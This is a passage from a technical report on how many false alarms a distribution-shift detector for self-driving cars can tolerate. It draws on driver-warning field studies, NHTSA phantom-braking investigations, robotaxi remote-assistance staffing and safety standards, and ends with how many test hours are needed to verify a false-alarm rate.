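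Hazards are also rare among the flagged scenes, so reviewers may overlook them. At the rates in the earlier example, 1,000 cars driving for one hour a day would flag about 45,000 harmless scenes and ten harmful ones each day. If reviewers wrongly cleared 5% of the harmful scenes, one would enter the training data every two days on average (own arithmetic). The review would also take staff time.

In the 2020 experiment, the autoencoder detected both failures in light rain before and after retraining, but two failures are too few to rule out a loss of sensitivity. In the 2021 tests, the largest autoencoder detected 73% of failures in rain before retraining on sunny scenes and about 91% afterward. One of the smallest became less sensitive on the jungle track, where detection fell from 36% to 28%.

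Retraining also changes what an alarm means. Stocco and Tonella update the monitor with unlabelled images that the driving network never learns from. After that, a low novelty score shows only that the car appeared to cope with something similar, not that the scene resembles the network's training data. Aslam and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also adding the flagged scene to the perception network's training data.

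*Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) studies forgetting in a monitor that tracks processor and memory use instead of camera images. After a software update changed what was normal, an operator started retraining on a mixture of 60% new and 40% old data. The monitor then had an F1 of 0.65 on the new data and 0.69 on the old. Keeping old examples preserved some of its earlier ability, but it still made many errors on both sets.

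Stocco and Tonella recommend retesting the monitor after every update. Engineers could test it on a separate set of known hazards and reject any update that stops it from flagging one of them. They would still not notice if an update stopped the monitor from flagging a hazard that nobody had recognised and added to the set.

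## Warnings to human drivers: how many false alarms people accept

The best measurements of how many false alarms drivers tolerate come from collision and lane warnings, which researchers have tested in ordinary cars for decades. After one of these warnings, the driver can look for something specific, such as a braking car or a lane line. A shift alarm indicates only that the camera image is unusual, so the false-alarm rates that drivers tolerated in these studies are probably upper limits for a shift detector.

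### Random alarms in fifteen cars

In *Inappropriate Alarm Rates and Driver Annoyance* (1996), Lerner, Dekker and colleagues installed an alarm in the private cars of 15 drivers for nine weeks. They did the work for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The alarm sounded at random times during normal driving, without detecting anything, because a working collision warning that deliberately misled drivers would have been dangerous.

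The researchers fitted a small lamp on the passenger's side to give the alarms some meaning. If the lamp blinked when the alarm sounded, the alarm was "real", and the driver earned four dollars by pressing a button in time. If it stayed dark, the alarm was false, and pressing the button cost the driver money. Drivers therefore had to look up and check each time, as they would with a genuine warning. Everyone got three real alarms in the first eight hours of driving each week, while the number of false alarms varied.

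| False alarms | Signal | Share of alarms that were real | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 an hour | Tone | 9% | Below the midpoint |
| 1 an hour | Voice | 27% | Below the midpoint |
| 1 an hour | Tone | 27% | Above the midpoint |
| 1 in 4 hours | Tone | 60% | Above the midpoint |
| 1 in 8 hours | Tone | 75% | Above the midpoint |

*From Lerner and colleagues. The third column is own arithmetic for the first eight hours of each week.*

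The drivers rated how acceptable a real warning system would be with the false-alarm rate they had just experienced. The three quieter tone conditions scored between about 5.9 and 6.8 on a scale from 1 to 9. The voice, which repeated "check light", was about as annoying once an hour as the tone was four times an hour. Eight of the 15 drivers brought this up themselves in the final interviews.

Lerner and colleagues conclude that false tones should not sound much more than once an hour, and that even this rate may be too high for many people. One false voice alarm an hour was clearly unacceptable. Most of the drop in annoyance was between four false tones an hour and one. The differences between one an hour and the two lower rates were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few drivers.

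Drivers also differed widely in how annoyed they were. A third of them gave average annoyance ratings of 2 or less out of 9, whatever the condition, but 40% to 50% of the ratings in the two worst conditions were at or above the point labelled "tolerable".

Drivers in the experiment who heard fewer false alarms also had a larger share of real ones, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the false-alarm rate. At one false alarm an hour, more than a quarter of the alarms were real and could earn the drivers money. If harmful shifts were as rare as in the earlier example, only about one in a hundred alarms from a shift detector with the same false-alarm rate would be real, so drivers would probably tolerate it less.

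### The Michigan field test

The *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Light-Vehicle Field Operational Test, Methodology and Results Report* by Sayer, Buonarosa and colleagues (2010) describes a later test of a system that did detect hazards. In the test, 108 people from Michigan each drove a Honda Accord fitted with the system for 40 days in place of their own car. The system recorded its warnings without giving them for the first 12 days, then spent the other 28 warning drivers about vehicles ahead, sharp curves, drifting out of the lane and unsafe lane changes.

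The drivers covered 213,309 miles in 6,164 hours, averaging 34.6 mph (56 km/h), or about 2.9 hours per 100 miles. The table uses this speed to convert the warnings from the 28 days into hourly rates. The researchers counted a warning as invalid if there was no actual threat.

| Warning | Warnings per hour | Invalid warnings per hour | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | 0.14 | 0.07 | 53% |
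| Sharp curve | 0.14 | 0.04 | 26% |
| Drifting out of the lane | 2.0 | 0.12 | 6% |
| Vehicle or object alongside | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1% |
| All | 2.9 | 0.23 | 8% |

*Counts from Sayer and colleagues; hourly rates and the last row are own arithmetic at 34.6 mph.*

The report's headline figure, an average across drivers, is slightly higher at 0.83 invalid warnings per 100 miles. That is 0.29 an hour, or about one every three and a half hours (own arithmetic).

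For *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS) Light Vehicle Field Operational Test Independent Evaluation*, Nodine, Lam and colleagues (2011) watched 16,915 videos of the system's warnings. They counted a lane warning as false if the car had not crossed a line, and a forward warning as false if nothing was in the car's path. By these definitions, 14% of the ordinary drift warnings and half of the forward warnings were false. Across all warning types, their results give about 0.4 false warnings an hour (own arithmetic).

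Some of these errors had the same kind of cause as a shift detector's false alarms. On dry roads, 11% of the drift warnings were false, compared with 58% on snow or slush and 46% on roads with salt residue. A strip of snow between tyre tracks can resemble a lane marking in the camera image. The false-alarm rate on some winter days can therefore be much higher than the yearly average.

Sayer and colleagues report that 72% of drivers would have liked the system in their own car, though a quarter of the younger drivers would not. The researchers think the rate of invalid warnings may have been too high for some people, even though it was well below the project's target. In the independent evaluation, a third of the drivers complained that unneeded warnings came too often. Such warnings annoyed 56% of drivers in their twenties, compared with 17% of those in their sixties.

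Professional drivers had similar views. Miller's *Integrated Safety Systems Get High Marks From Drivers Who Participated in Testing* reports on 18 lorry drivers who tested a version of the system for ten months. They said it helped them avoid accidents but called its frequent false alarms "annoyances".

### Unnecessary warnings that drivers understand

A warning can be correct and still require no response. In the Michigan test, only 13% of the valid warnings came in situations where the driver had to brake or steer hard to avoid a likely crash. Most drivers still wanted the system, even though they received about 2.6 unnecessary or invalid warnings an hour if the other 87% count as unnecessary (own arithmetic).

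This standard is too strict for lane warnings, because a gentle correction may be enough for a drifting car. But during the 28 days, 38% of the sampled drift warnings came when the driver had left the lane on purpose, usually by changing lanes without signalling, so no correction was needed. That is about 0.8 such warnings an hour (own arithmetic). These drivers knew why the seat had vibrated and could prevent the next warning by using the indicator. Many did so, and ordinary drift warnings fell from 11.2 per 100 miles in the silent period to 5.8 once drivers could feel them.

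Drivers cared less about how often a warning came than about whether it made sense. They rated the lane warnings well, although these were by far the most frequent. The forward warnings came only about once in seven hours, but more than half were invalid. Drivers rated them and the curve warnings lowest. Many forward warnings were for a road sign straight ahead as the car entered a bend. Nodine and colleagues also note that many people disliked warnings with no threat present more than unnecessary warnings about something real.

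Familiarity may help too. The one-third of drivers who got the most warnings per mile agreed more strongly that they always understood the reason for a warning (5.2 out of 7) than the one-third who got the fewest (4.5). The drivers who got more warnings may have learned from them how the system worked.

The warning types may have differed partly because of how the car delivered them. An ordinary drift warning vibrated the seat, while a forward warning combined a sound with a short brake pulse, the feature drivers disliked most. The least annoying signal was a yellow light in the door mirror that showed when a vehicle was in the blind spot. Drivers saw it only when they looked at the mirror, and more than half named the blind-spot lights as their favorite part of the system.

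A shift alarm lacks most of what made these unnecessary warnings tolerable. A driver warned about a vehicle ahead can look up and check, but after a shift alarm in low sun, the driver sees an ordinary road and cannot tell whether the perception network has missed a lorry. Even a correct alarm will often look false, because the network may miss something that the driver can see clearly. Drivers also can't prevent a shift alarm as they can prevent some warnings by using the indicator, because they can't move the sun or repaint the road. The alarms in these studies were also brief, while a shift alarm in low sun can last for many minutes.

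### How false alarms cost safety

Lerner and colleagues describe two harms of false alarms. Annoyed drivers may avoid or disable the system, and so lose its correct warnings too. Drivers who leave it on may react to correct warnings more slowly and less reliably.

The second effect can arise from sensible behaviour. A driver who trusts an alarm starts to brake while still looking for the hazard. After several false alarms, the driver may reasonably look first and brake only if necessary, and later may stop looking at all. Each change saves effort when the alarm is false but delays the driver's response when the hazard is real.

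In the Michigan data, drivers began to brake on average 1.03 seconds after the system detected a threat ahead when it gave no audible warning, and 0.58 seconds after when it did. A car at 100 km/h travels about 12 metres in the 0.45 seconds saved (own arithmetic). A driver who had learned to spend half a second checking before braking would lose all of that gain.

The test provides only limited evidence that unneeded warnings led drivers to distrust the system or begin to ignore it. Some people in the focus groups said this had happened to them, but the evaluation doesn't report how many or compare their braking with that of the others. Of the 108 drivers, 38 used the button that temporarily muted the sounds, and only nine used it more than five times. The rate of drift warnings stayed low in the second half of the 28 days, so the improvement in lane keeping had not worn off by then. Drivers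 who own such a car for years might behave differently.

In the Michigan test, a real hazard on the road could restore some of the trust that drivers had lost because of a false warning. A shift detector would rarely regain trust this way, because drivers can seldom confirm that its alarms were correct.

### When the car brakes by itself

A false warning distracts the driver, but a false braking action can cause a crash directly. Whether it does depends on how much speed the car loses and how closely the next vehicle follows. If the driver behind reacts after a delay and then brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by

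distance lost = speed lost × delay.

At 100 km/h, a car following one second behind has a gap of about 28 metres. If the front car slows by 15 mph (24 km/h) and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 10 metres and the cars don't touch. If the front car brakes to a stop, the follower needs a gap of 42 metres to avoid a collision, so it hits the front car (own arithmetic). Drivers in the Michigan test followed the vehicle ahead by one second or less for 21% to 24% of the measured time.

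The US standard for automatic emergency braking, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024), includes two tests for false braking. According to 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks in one test, and between two vehicles outside its path in the other. The standard also requires these systems to work at speeds of up to about 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and 73 km/h for pedestrians.

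Both tests check for known mistakes, such as treating a flat piece of metal as an obstacle. They don't measure false alarms per driving hour. They also don't include shadows, low sun or fresh lane paint, so a car could pass both and still brake for shadows on the motorway.

The best source of evidence from public roads is the investigations by the regulator, NHTSA, which start mainly from drivers' complaints. Claims Journal's *U.S. Probes Nissan’s Top Model Over Sudden Unintended Braking* (2019) gives the Nissan figures below. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) gives those for the Honda Accord and CR-V, and the agency's notice of a later investigation, also titled *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, gives those for the Insight and Passport. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the Tesla investigation, gives the Tesla figures.

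| Vehicles | Number covered | Complaints or reports | Crashes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, 2019 | More than 550,000 | More than 840 | 14 |
| Honda Accord and CR-V, 2022 | 1,732,000 | 278 | 6 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2026 | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 |

*The Honda Accord and CR-V row counts only complaints to the regulator. The other rows include reports to the manufacturer.*

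Reports of problems can increase considerably after an investigation opens. By April 2024, when NHTSA extended the Accord and CR-V case to newer models, it had reports of 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. The notice, as published by autoevolution, lists 1,294 complaints. An investigation can also continue on the basis of far fewer complaints. Carscoops reports that NHTSA stepped up its investigation of the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas after 44 complaints, which included one crash and four injuries.

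The Tesla case is closest to a shift detector's problem, although it concerned adaptive cruise control and the Autopilot functions rather than emergency braking. When the case opened in February 2022, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported 354 complaints in nine months and about 416,000 affected cars. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds on a fast road with nothing ahead. Many of these events happened in sunshine with shadows on the road, and such harmless changes in appearance also raise novelty scores. Some of the data were consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

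NHTSA found no crashes and closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. Drivers had usually overridden the braking with the accelerator, and the gap to the vehicles behind had not closed enough to cause a collision. Software updates in early 2022 had targeted the problem, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency notes that closing the case does not rule out a safety defect.

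Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often cars brake falsely, because most drivers never file one. They do suggest what rate is too high, since 278 complaints about the 1,732,000 Hondas were enough to start a federal investigation. If each car had been driven an hour a day for three years by the time the investigation opened, that is one complaint per 6.8 million or so driving hours. The cars would have braked falsely about once in 68,000 hours if one false braking in 100 led to a complaint, or once in 6,800 hours if one in 1,000 did (own arithmetic).

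### Tolerable rates for three kinds of response

The two studies support a similar range for a tone. Lerner's drivers accepted one false tone in four hours and were close to their limit at one an hour. Most of the Michigan drivers accepted 0.3 to 0.4 false warnings an hour from a system that also gave many correct ones. None of the experiments varied how often a silent light came on, but a light should disturb people less than a tone, so a range of one to four false alarms an hour is plausible. This range assumes that the driver may ignore the light, which would have little value if every driver did so.

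A spoken takeover request is more disruptive than a tone. In Lerner's experiment, a voice was about as annoying as a tone that sounded four times as often. If that ratio also holds at lower rates, and drivers accept between one false alarm every four hours and one an hour from a tone, they would accept between one every 16 hours and one every four hours from a voice. Taking over the car demands more than checking a lamp, so drivers may accept even fewer.

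A limit of one false activation in 10,000 hours is probably too generous for hard braking, because it is within the range of rates at which the Honda investigation may have begun. Drivers might tolerate false activations more often when these cause only a mild loss of speed that they can override, as in the Tesla case, but the complaint data cannot show how much more often.

These limits apply to average drivers. A carmaker would need to stay near the lower end of each range to keep the most easily annoyed third of its customers from muting the system.

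| Response to an alarm | Tolerable false alarms per driving hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Warning light without sound | About 1 to 4 | Inferred from the results for tones |
| Short tone, for comparison | About 0.25 to 1 | Measured with 15 drivers; the Michigan test fits this range |
| Spoken takeover request | About 0.06 to 0.25 | Inferred; the only measured result is that 1 an hour is too many |
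| Hard braking | Below 0.0001 | Inferred from complaints and an assumed reporting rate |

*Own estimates from the studies and investigations above. Each figure counts alarm episodes, not frames.*

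## Automated fleets: who answers an alarm, and how a rate could be verified

A driver who gets a false alarm can look up, see an ordinary road and carry on. A robotaxi has no driver, so the car has to respond and the operator bears the consequences. The car can record the event, slow down, request advice from a remote worker, or stop. A conditionally automated car, which drives itself but may need its driver to take over, can also hand over control. The consequences of a false alarm range from using a little storage space to blocking a motorway lane, so each response needs its own limit on false alarms.

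### What each response costs

Recording the event for later analysis, as Fertig and colleagues propose, disturbs nobody and lets the cars keep running, but the reviewers' time is limited. If 3,000 cars each drive ten hours a day and 20 reviewers each check 400 clips a day, the team can review 0.27 clips per driving hour. At 45 false episodes an hour, as in the earlier example, the fleet would record 1.35 million clips a day. The reviewers would see one in 169 (own arithmetic), so they would miss most recordings of harmful shifts.

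A car that slows from 50 to 40 km/h for 20 seconds shortens its braking distance by about 36% and arrives four seconds later. At 45 false episodes an hour, it would lose three minutes every hour. An operator that accepts 1% longer journeys could tolerate nine such episodes an hour (own arithmetic). Passengers might object at a lower rate, and the car would have to slow gently, because Tesla drivers complained about sudden losses of speed on an open road.

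Handing control to the person on board works only if that person is fit to drive. A false request takes away the free time the system was meant to provide, so the earlier estimate of one spoken takeover request every four to 16 hours applies here too.

Remote workers help when a driverless vehicle is unsure how to proceed. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the US senator Edward Markey in a letter that its remote specialists give information or advice but cannot steer or brake. If nobody answers a request, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the motorway. A false alarm when every worker is busy can therefore lead to an unnecessary stop.

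Stopping is the most disruptive response. Tiancheng Lou, chief technology officer of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, said in the company's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that the public will not accept a car that stops dead on a fast road and waits for rescue. According to Lou, Pony.ai's cars keep driving after a component fails, choose a secure spot and pull over, and a ground crew can reach them within minutes. That works well for a broken part with a backup, but after a shift alarm, the car has to reach the roadside using the same perception network whose reliability is now in doubt.

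Stops are worse when many cars make them at once. Caixin Global's *China robotaxi firms expand fleets despite regulatory pause* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stalled in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, and that regulators tightened their rules as a result. The report calls this a mass failure and doesn't connect it with a shift detector, but a detector that stopped every car when the weather suddenly changed would have much the same effect on a city's traffic.

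### How many remote workers a fleet needs

The cost of asking for remote help depends on how often the cars ask and how long each request takes:

workers busy per car = alarm episodes per hour × handling time in hours.

If each car raises 45 false episodes an hour and a worker spends 30 seconds on each, one car takes up 0.375 of a worker's time, and 3,000 cars would keep 1,125 workers busy. At one false episode an hour per car, the same fleet would keep 25 workers busy (own arithmetic).

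A worker may need more than thirty seconds to handle a shift alarm. Motional, another robotaxi developer, describes a car that stops at an unusual pick-up area and sends its proposed plan to a worker, who approves or replaces it. That is a narrow question, whereas after a shift alarm the worker would have to search the whole scene for something the network might have missed.

Some operators also let remote workers drive the car, which takes longer than giving advice. According to an account published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, remote drivers at Baidu's support centre in Wuhan can steer, brake and accelerate a car that needs help. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. If each false alarm led to two minutes of remote driving, one false alarm per car per hour would occupy 100 workers in a fleet of 3,000 cars (own arithmetic).

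Long benign shifts are even harder to staff. If low sun kept the novelty score above the threshold for 20 minutes and a worker had to watch the car throughout, one such episode an hour would occupy 1,000 workers for the same fleet (own arithmetic). The worker could instead dismiss the alarm after 30 seconds, but the alarm would then have to stay off for the rest of the drive into the sun, so it would give no warning if the glare later hid a lorry.

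A fleet also needs more workers than are busy on average, because alarms arrive at uneven intervals. If 25 workers are busy on average, about a quarter of the alarms have to wait when 30 are on duty, and about 4% when 35 are (own calculation, assuming random arrivals and exponentially distributed handling times).

Weather can set off far more alarms at once. Wong, in *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, describes a hailstorm over Beijing in September 2025, when Pony.ai's emergency systems pulled cars over. One remote worker spent several hours checking that each car had stopped safely and calling the passengers still inside. The hail was a real hazard, but low sun can also reach every westbound car in a city at once. If it set off false alarms in 300 cars together, 35 workers taking 30 seconds for each would reach the last car after four minutes (own arithmetic). Zoox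 plans for overload by calling in more staff, moving requests to another centre or making fewer robotaxis available, in which case false alarms lose the company rides.

Even a prompt answer comes too late for an immediate hazard. In its letter to Markey, Waymo puts the average time between a request and the advice at "a matter of seconds" and says the requests aren't designed to help the car avoid collisions. A car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in ten seconds (own arithmetic). If the network has missed a pedestrian, the car must slow down before the worker looks.

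Needless requests also give workers more chances to make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. If 1,600 cars were driving at any moment and each raised one false alarm an hour, workers would answer about 38,000 false alarms a day. If one answer in 10,000 were wrong, there would be about four wrong answers a day (own arithmetic). Operators say the driving system can reject wrong answers, so it might reject some of these, but it didn't reject the one about the school bus.

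### What operators disclose

Senator Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 and asked how often remote workers step in. His office reports that all seven refused to say. Waymo treats the figure as a trade secret, but it wrote that requests for help per mile have fallen and that the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent per 43 vehicles. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) put the fleet at 3,500 vehicles and more than 500,000 paid trips a week by June, but gave no new figure for the agents. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Pony.ai expected to reach one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of 2025. Wong quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate of six vehicles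 per remote worker at present and 26 by 2035.

| Operator or estimate | Vehicles per remote worker | Alarms per vehicle per hour that would keep every worker busy |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | 2.8 |
| Pony.ai, target for the end of 2025 | 30 | 4.0 |
| Goldman Sachs, present | 6 | 20 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2035 | 26 | 4.6 |

*The last column is own arithmetic at 30 seconds per alarm.*

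Goldman's present figure may differ from the companies' own because they count workers differently. Waymo counts the agents on duty. If Goldman counts everyone employed, and each post is staffed day and night by about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, six vehicles per employee would be about 25 per worker on duty (own arithmetic).

Waymo's weekly totals allow a closer estimate. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet provides about 400,000 rides, so the agents have at most 106 seconds for each ride. That time also has to cover their other work, from checking whether a car is clean to dealing with collisions. The cars drive about four million miles a week. If they average 15 mph, that takes 267,000 hours, which means about 1,590 cars are on the road on average. One false alarm per driving hour would then occupy 13 of the 70 agents, and 45 an hour would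 require nearly 600. The derived figures are this report's own calculations.

A fleet staffed like Waymo's could probably handle an occasional false alarm, but 45 an hour would require more than eight times its remote workforce. A detector could reduce the load from brief alarms by withdrawing its request for help if the score falls within a few seconds, much as Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests themselves.

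Fleet operators report that their vehicles need less help than they used to. A Pony.ai worker interviewed by Wong remembered five or six takeovers a day in a test car in 2021, when a safety operator still sat on board. Motional states that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. If all other kinds of request had stayed as frequent, the total would have fallen by 89% (own arithmetic), but Motional gives only the shares.

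These improvements came largely from cars learning to drive around obstacles that once made them stop and request help. They don't show that a shift detector would raise fewer false alarms, because a car may learn to pass a street-cleaning lorry without help while the lorry still produces unusual activations. The examples in the letters are mostly closed roads, blocked lanes and similar obstacles, and the companies don't say whether a detector that reads activations ever triggers a request for help.

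### An alarm budget for each response

Waymo's figures also give a rough budget for false alarms sent to remote workers. If its 70 remote agents spent a tenth of their time on false alarms, they could handle 840 an hour. That is about 0.5 false alarms per driving hour with 1,590 cars on the road, or 0.3 with all 3,000.

For stops, the number of spoiled rides is a better measure. Waymo's fleet drives about 0.67 hours for each paid ride, including the empty miles between rides. An operator that accepts one needless stop in 1,000 rides can therefore allow 0.0015 stops an hour, or one in about 670 driving hours. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would still make 400 needless stops a week.

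| Response to an alarm | Tolerable false alarms per driving hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event | No fixed limit; about 0.3 if people check every clip | 20 reviewers for 3,000 cars |
| Slow down gently | Up to about 9 | Journeys 1% longer; passengers may accept fewer |
| Ask a remote worker | About 0.3 to 0.5 | A tenth of remote workers' time, 30 seconds per alarm |
| Hand over to the person on board | About 0.06 to 0.25 | Inferred from studies of warnings to drivers |
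| Pull over | About 0.0015 | One needless stop in 1,000 rides |
| Stop in a fast traffic lane | Below 0.0001 | Assumed to be no more tolerable than false hard braking |

*Own estimates. Each figure counts alarm episodes, not frames.*

These budgets depend on assumptions that are easy to change. The third budget would double if an operator let false alarms take up 20% of its workers' time, and the fifth would fall to a tenth of its value if the operator tolerated only one spoiled ride in 10,000. The ranking of the responses is more certain than the values. The budget for pulling over is at least 200 times smaller than the budget for asking a remote worker, mainly because a worker can dismiss a false alarm in seconds while the passengers are still moving.

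*TRIM* recommends choosing a monitor's threshold by weighing the harm of missed errors against the harm of false alarms. A car with several possible responses would therefore need several thresholds. A moderately high novelty score could start a recording, a higher one could slow the car, and only an extreme one could make it pull over. This spares passengers most of the false alarms, but it works only if harmful shifts also produce the highest scores. The image benchmarks and the tests in unfamiliar cities give little reason to expect that.

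### What the safety standards require

An operator can't take its false-alarm limit from a standard, because none of the four documents most relevant to such a detector appears to set a maximum number of false alarms, takeover requests or unnecessary stops per hour. They mostly require developers to set and justify their own limits.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no part has failed, such as a network that misses a pedestrian in glare. It leaves developers to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Fertig and colleagues note that the standard also requires monitoring after approval, when customers drive the car on public roads, to find hazardous situations that the tests didn't cover. A detector that records unusual scenes suits this monitoring well, and its false alarms only take up reviewers' time.

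ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar thinking to components that use machine learning. UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers build one by starting from the safety requirements of the whole vehicle and deriving separate requirements for each learned component. The case must also include evidence that the vehicle will remain safe throughout its life, so the system has to keep checking on the road that it meets its requirements and log any violations.

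The same review calls for a written strategy for monitor alerts that defines the immediate action, assesses the effect of the alert and sets out how to correct the problem. Once engineers have decided that the car will pull over, they can determine how many needless stops are safe and add that alarm budget to the detector's requirements. Without it, a detector could meet a requirement for the share of shifts detected and still stop the car for harmless changes such as shadows.

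UN Regulation 157 is more specific, because it covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. After a takeover request, the driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car may begin to stop itself. At 100 km/h, the car covers about 280 metres in that time (own arithmetic), still relying on the perception that caused the alarm. The regulation doesn't limit how often the car may issue these requests, but it requires the car to record each one and when the system was switched on and off, so an authority could calculate an hourly rate.

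A single false-alarm limit for all cars would make little sense, because the tolerable rate depends on how the car responds to an alarm. The limit would be too strict for alarms that trigger a recording or too lax for alarms that stop the car. But without a common limit, outsiders can judge a detector only if its developer publishes both the false-alarm budget and the measured rate. The replies to Markey suggest that companies are reluctant to publish even simpler figures.

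### How many hours of driving a claim needs

A detector that raises no alarm during a test may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting none in T hours is

P(no alarms) = e^(−λT).

If a detector raises false alarms at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that it raises none in T hours falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T hours without a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about 3/T per hour. Showing that a detector raises less than one false alarm per 100 hours takes about 300 hours without a false alarm.

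| Rate to be shown, per driving hour | Response it would suit | Alarm-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Ask a remote worker | 6 |
| Below 0.06 | Hand over, strict end of the range | 50 |
| Below 0.01 | — | 300 |
| Below 0.0015 | Pull over | 2,000 |
| Below 0.0001 | Stop in a fast lane | 30,000 |

*Own arithmetic.*

These are minimum times, and a good detector can fail such a short test. One that raises a false alarm every 400 hours on average has a quarter of the allowed rate of one per 100 hours, but only a 47% chance of getting through 300 hours without an alarm. A longer test can allow for a few alarms. With up to four in 1,000 hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is below one per 100 hours, and the same detector would pass 89% of the time (own arithmetic).

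The usual research datasets are far too small for this. All 5.6 hours of nuScenes could show no better than 0.54 false alarms an hour, and researchers need most of it for training. The 150 test scenes used for *TRIM* last 50 minutes, so even a monitor that raised no alarms could show no better than 3.6 an hour. The 500 validation images of Cityscapes could show no better than about 0.6% per frame, and still images can't show how alarm frames would group into episodes (all own arithmetic).

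Much longer open recordings exist, such as BDD100K, which includes 100,000 videos of about 40 seconds each. That is roughly 1,100 hours, enough in principle to show a false-alarm rate below 0.003 an hour (own arithmetic). Henriksson and colleagues and the developers of the box monitor BAM both tested detectors on this dataset, but they used still images and did not count alarms on the videos. Clips of 40 seconds would also cut long episodes short. If low sun kept a detector firing for 20 minutes, a clip from that period would show an alarm from beginning to end, but not how long it had already lasted.

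Such a test would need fewer labels than most because reviewers would have to judge only the moments when the detector fired, about 1,100 clips for a detector with one episode an hour. Engineers would still have to test the detector on known hazards at the same threshold, because a detector that never fires would pass the first test.

Hours of driving are also not independent. Ten cars that each drive one hour a day in the same city collect 300 hours in a month, but they cover only 30 days of weather. If none of those days produced an alarm, the detector could still raise alarms on up to about one day in ten (own arithmetic, 95% upper limit). A summer month would also contain no low winter sun, however many cars took part.

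Operators with large fleets could collect the hours quickly. On the estimate above, Waymo's cars drive a combined 30,000 hours in about 19 hours. Waiting for different seasons and new cities would take longer. The operator could run the detector silently and record when it would have raised an alarm, as the Michigan researchers did at the start of their test. The operator would also have to repeat at least part of the count after retraining the detector or the perception network.

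Outsiders could check the result without seeing all of the company's data. According to Waymo's letter, TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote-assistance programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres and compared Waymo's practices with an industry guideline. An auditor could similarly check a silent test's driving hours, its rule for grouping frames into episodes and a random sample of the alarms the operator had classified as false.
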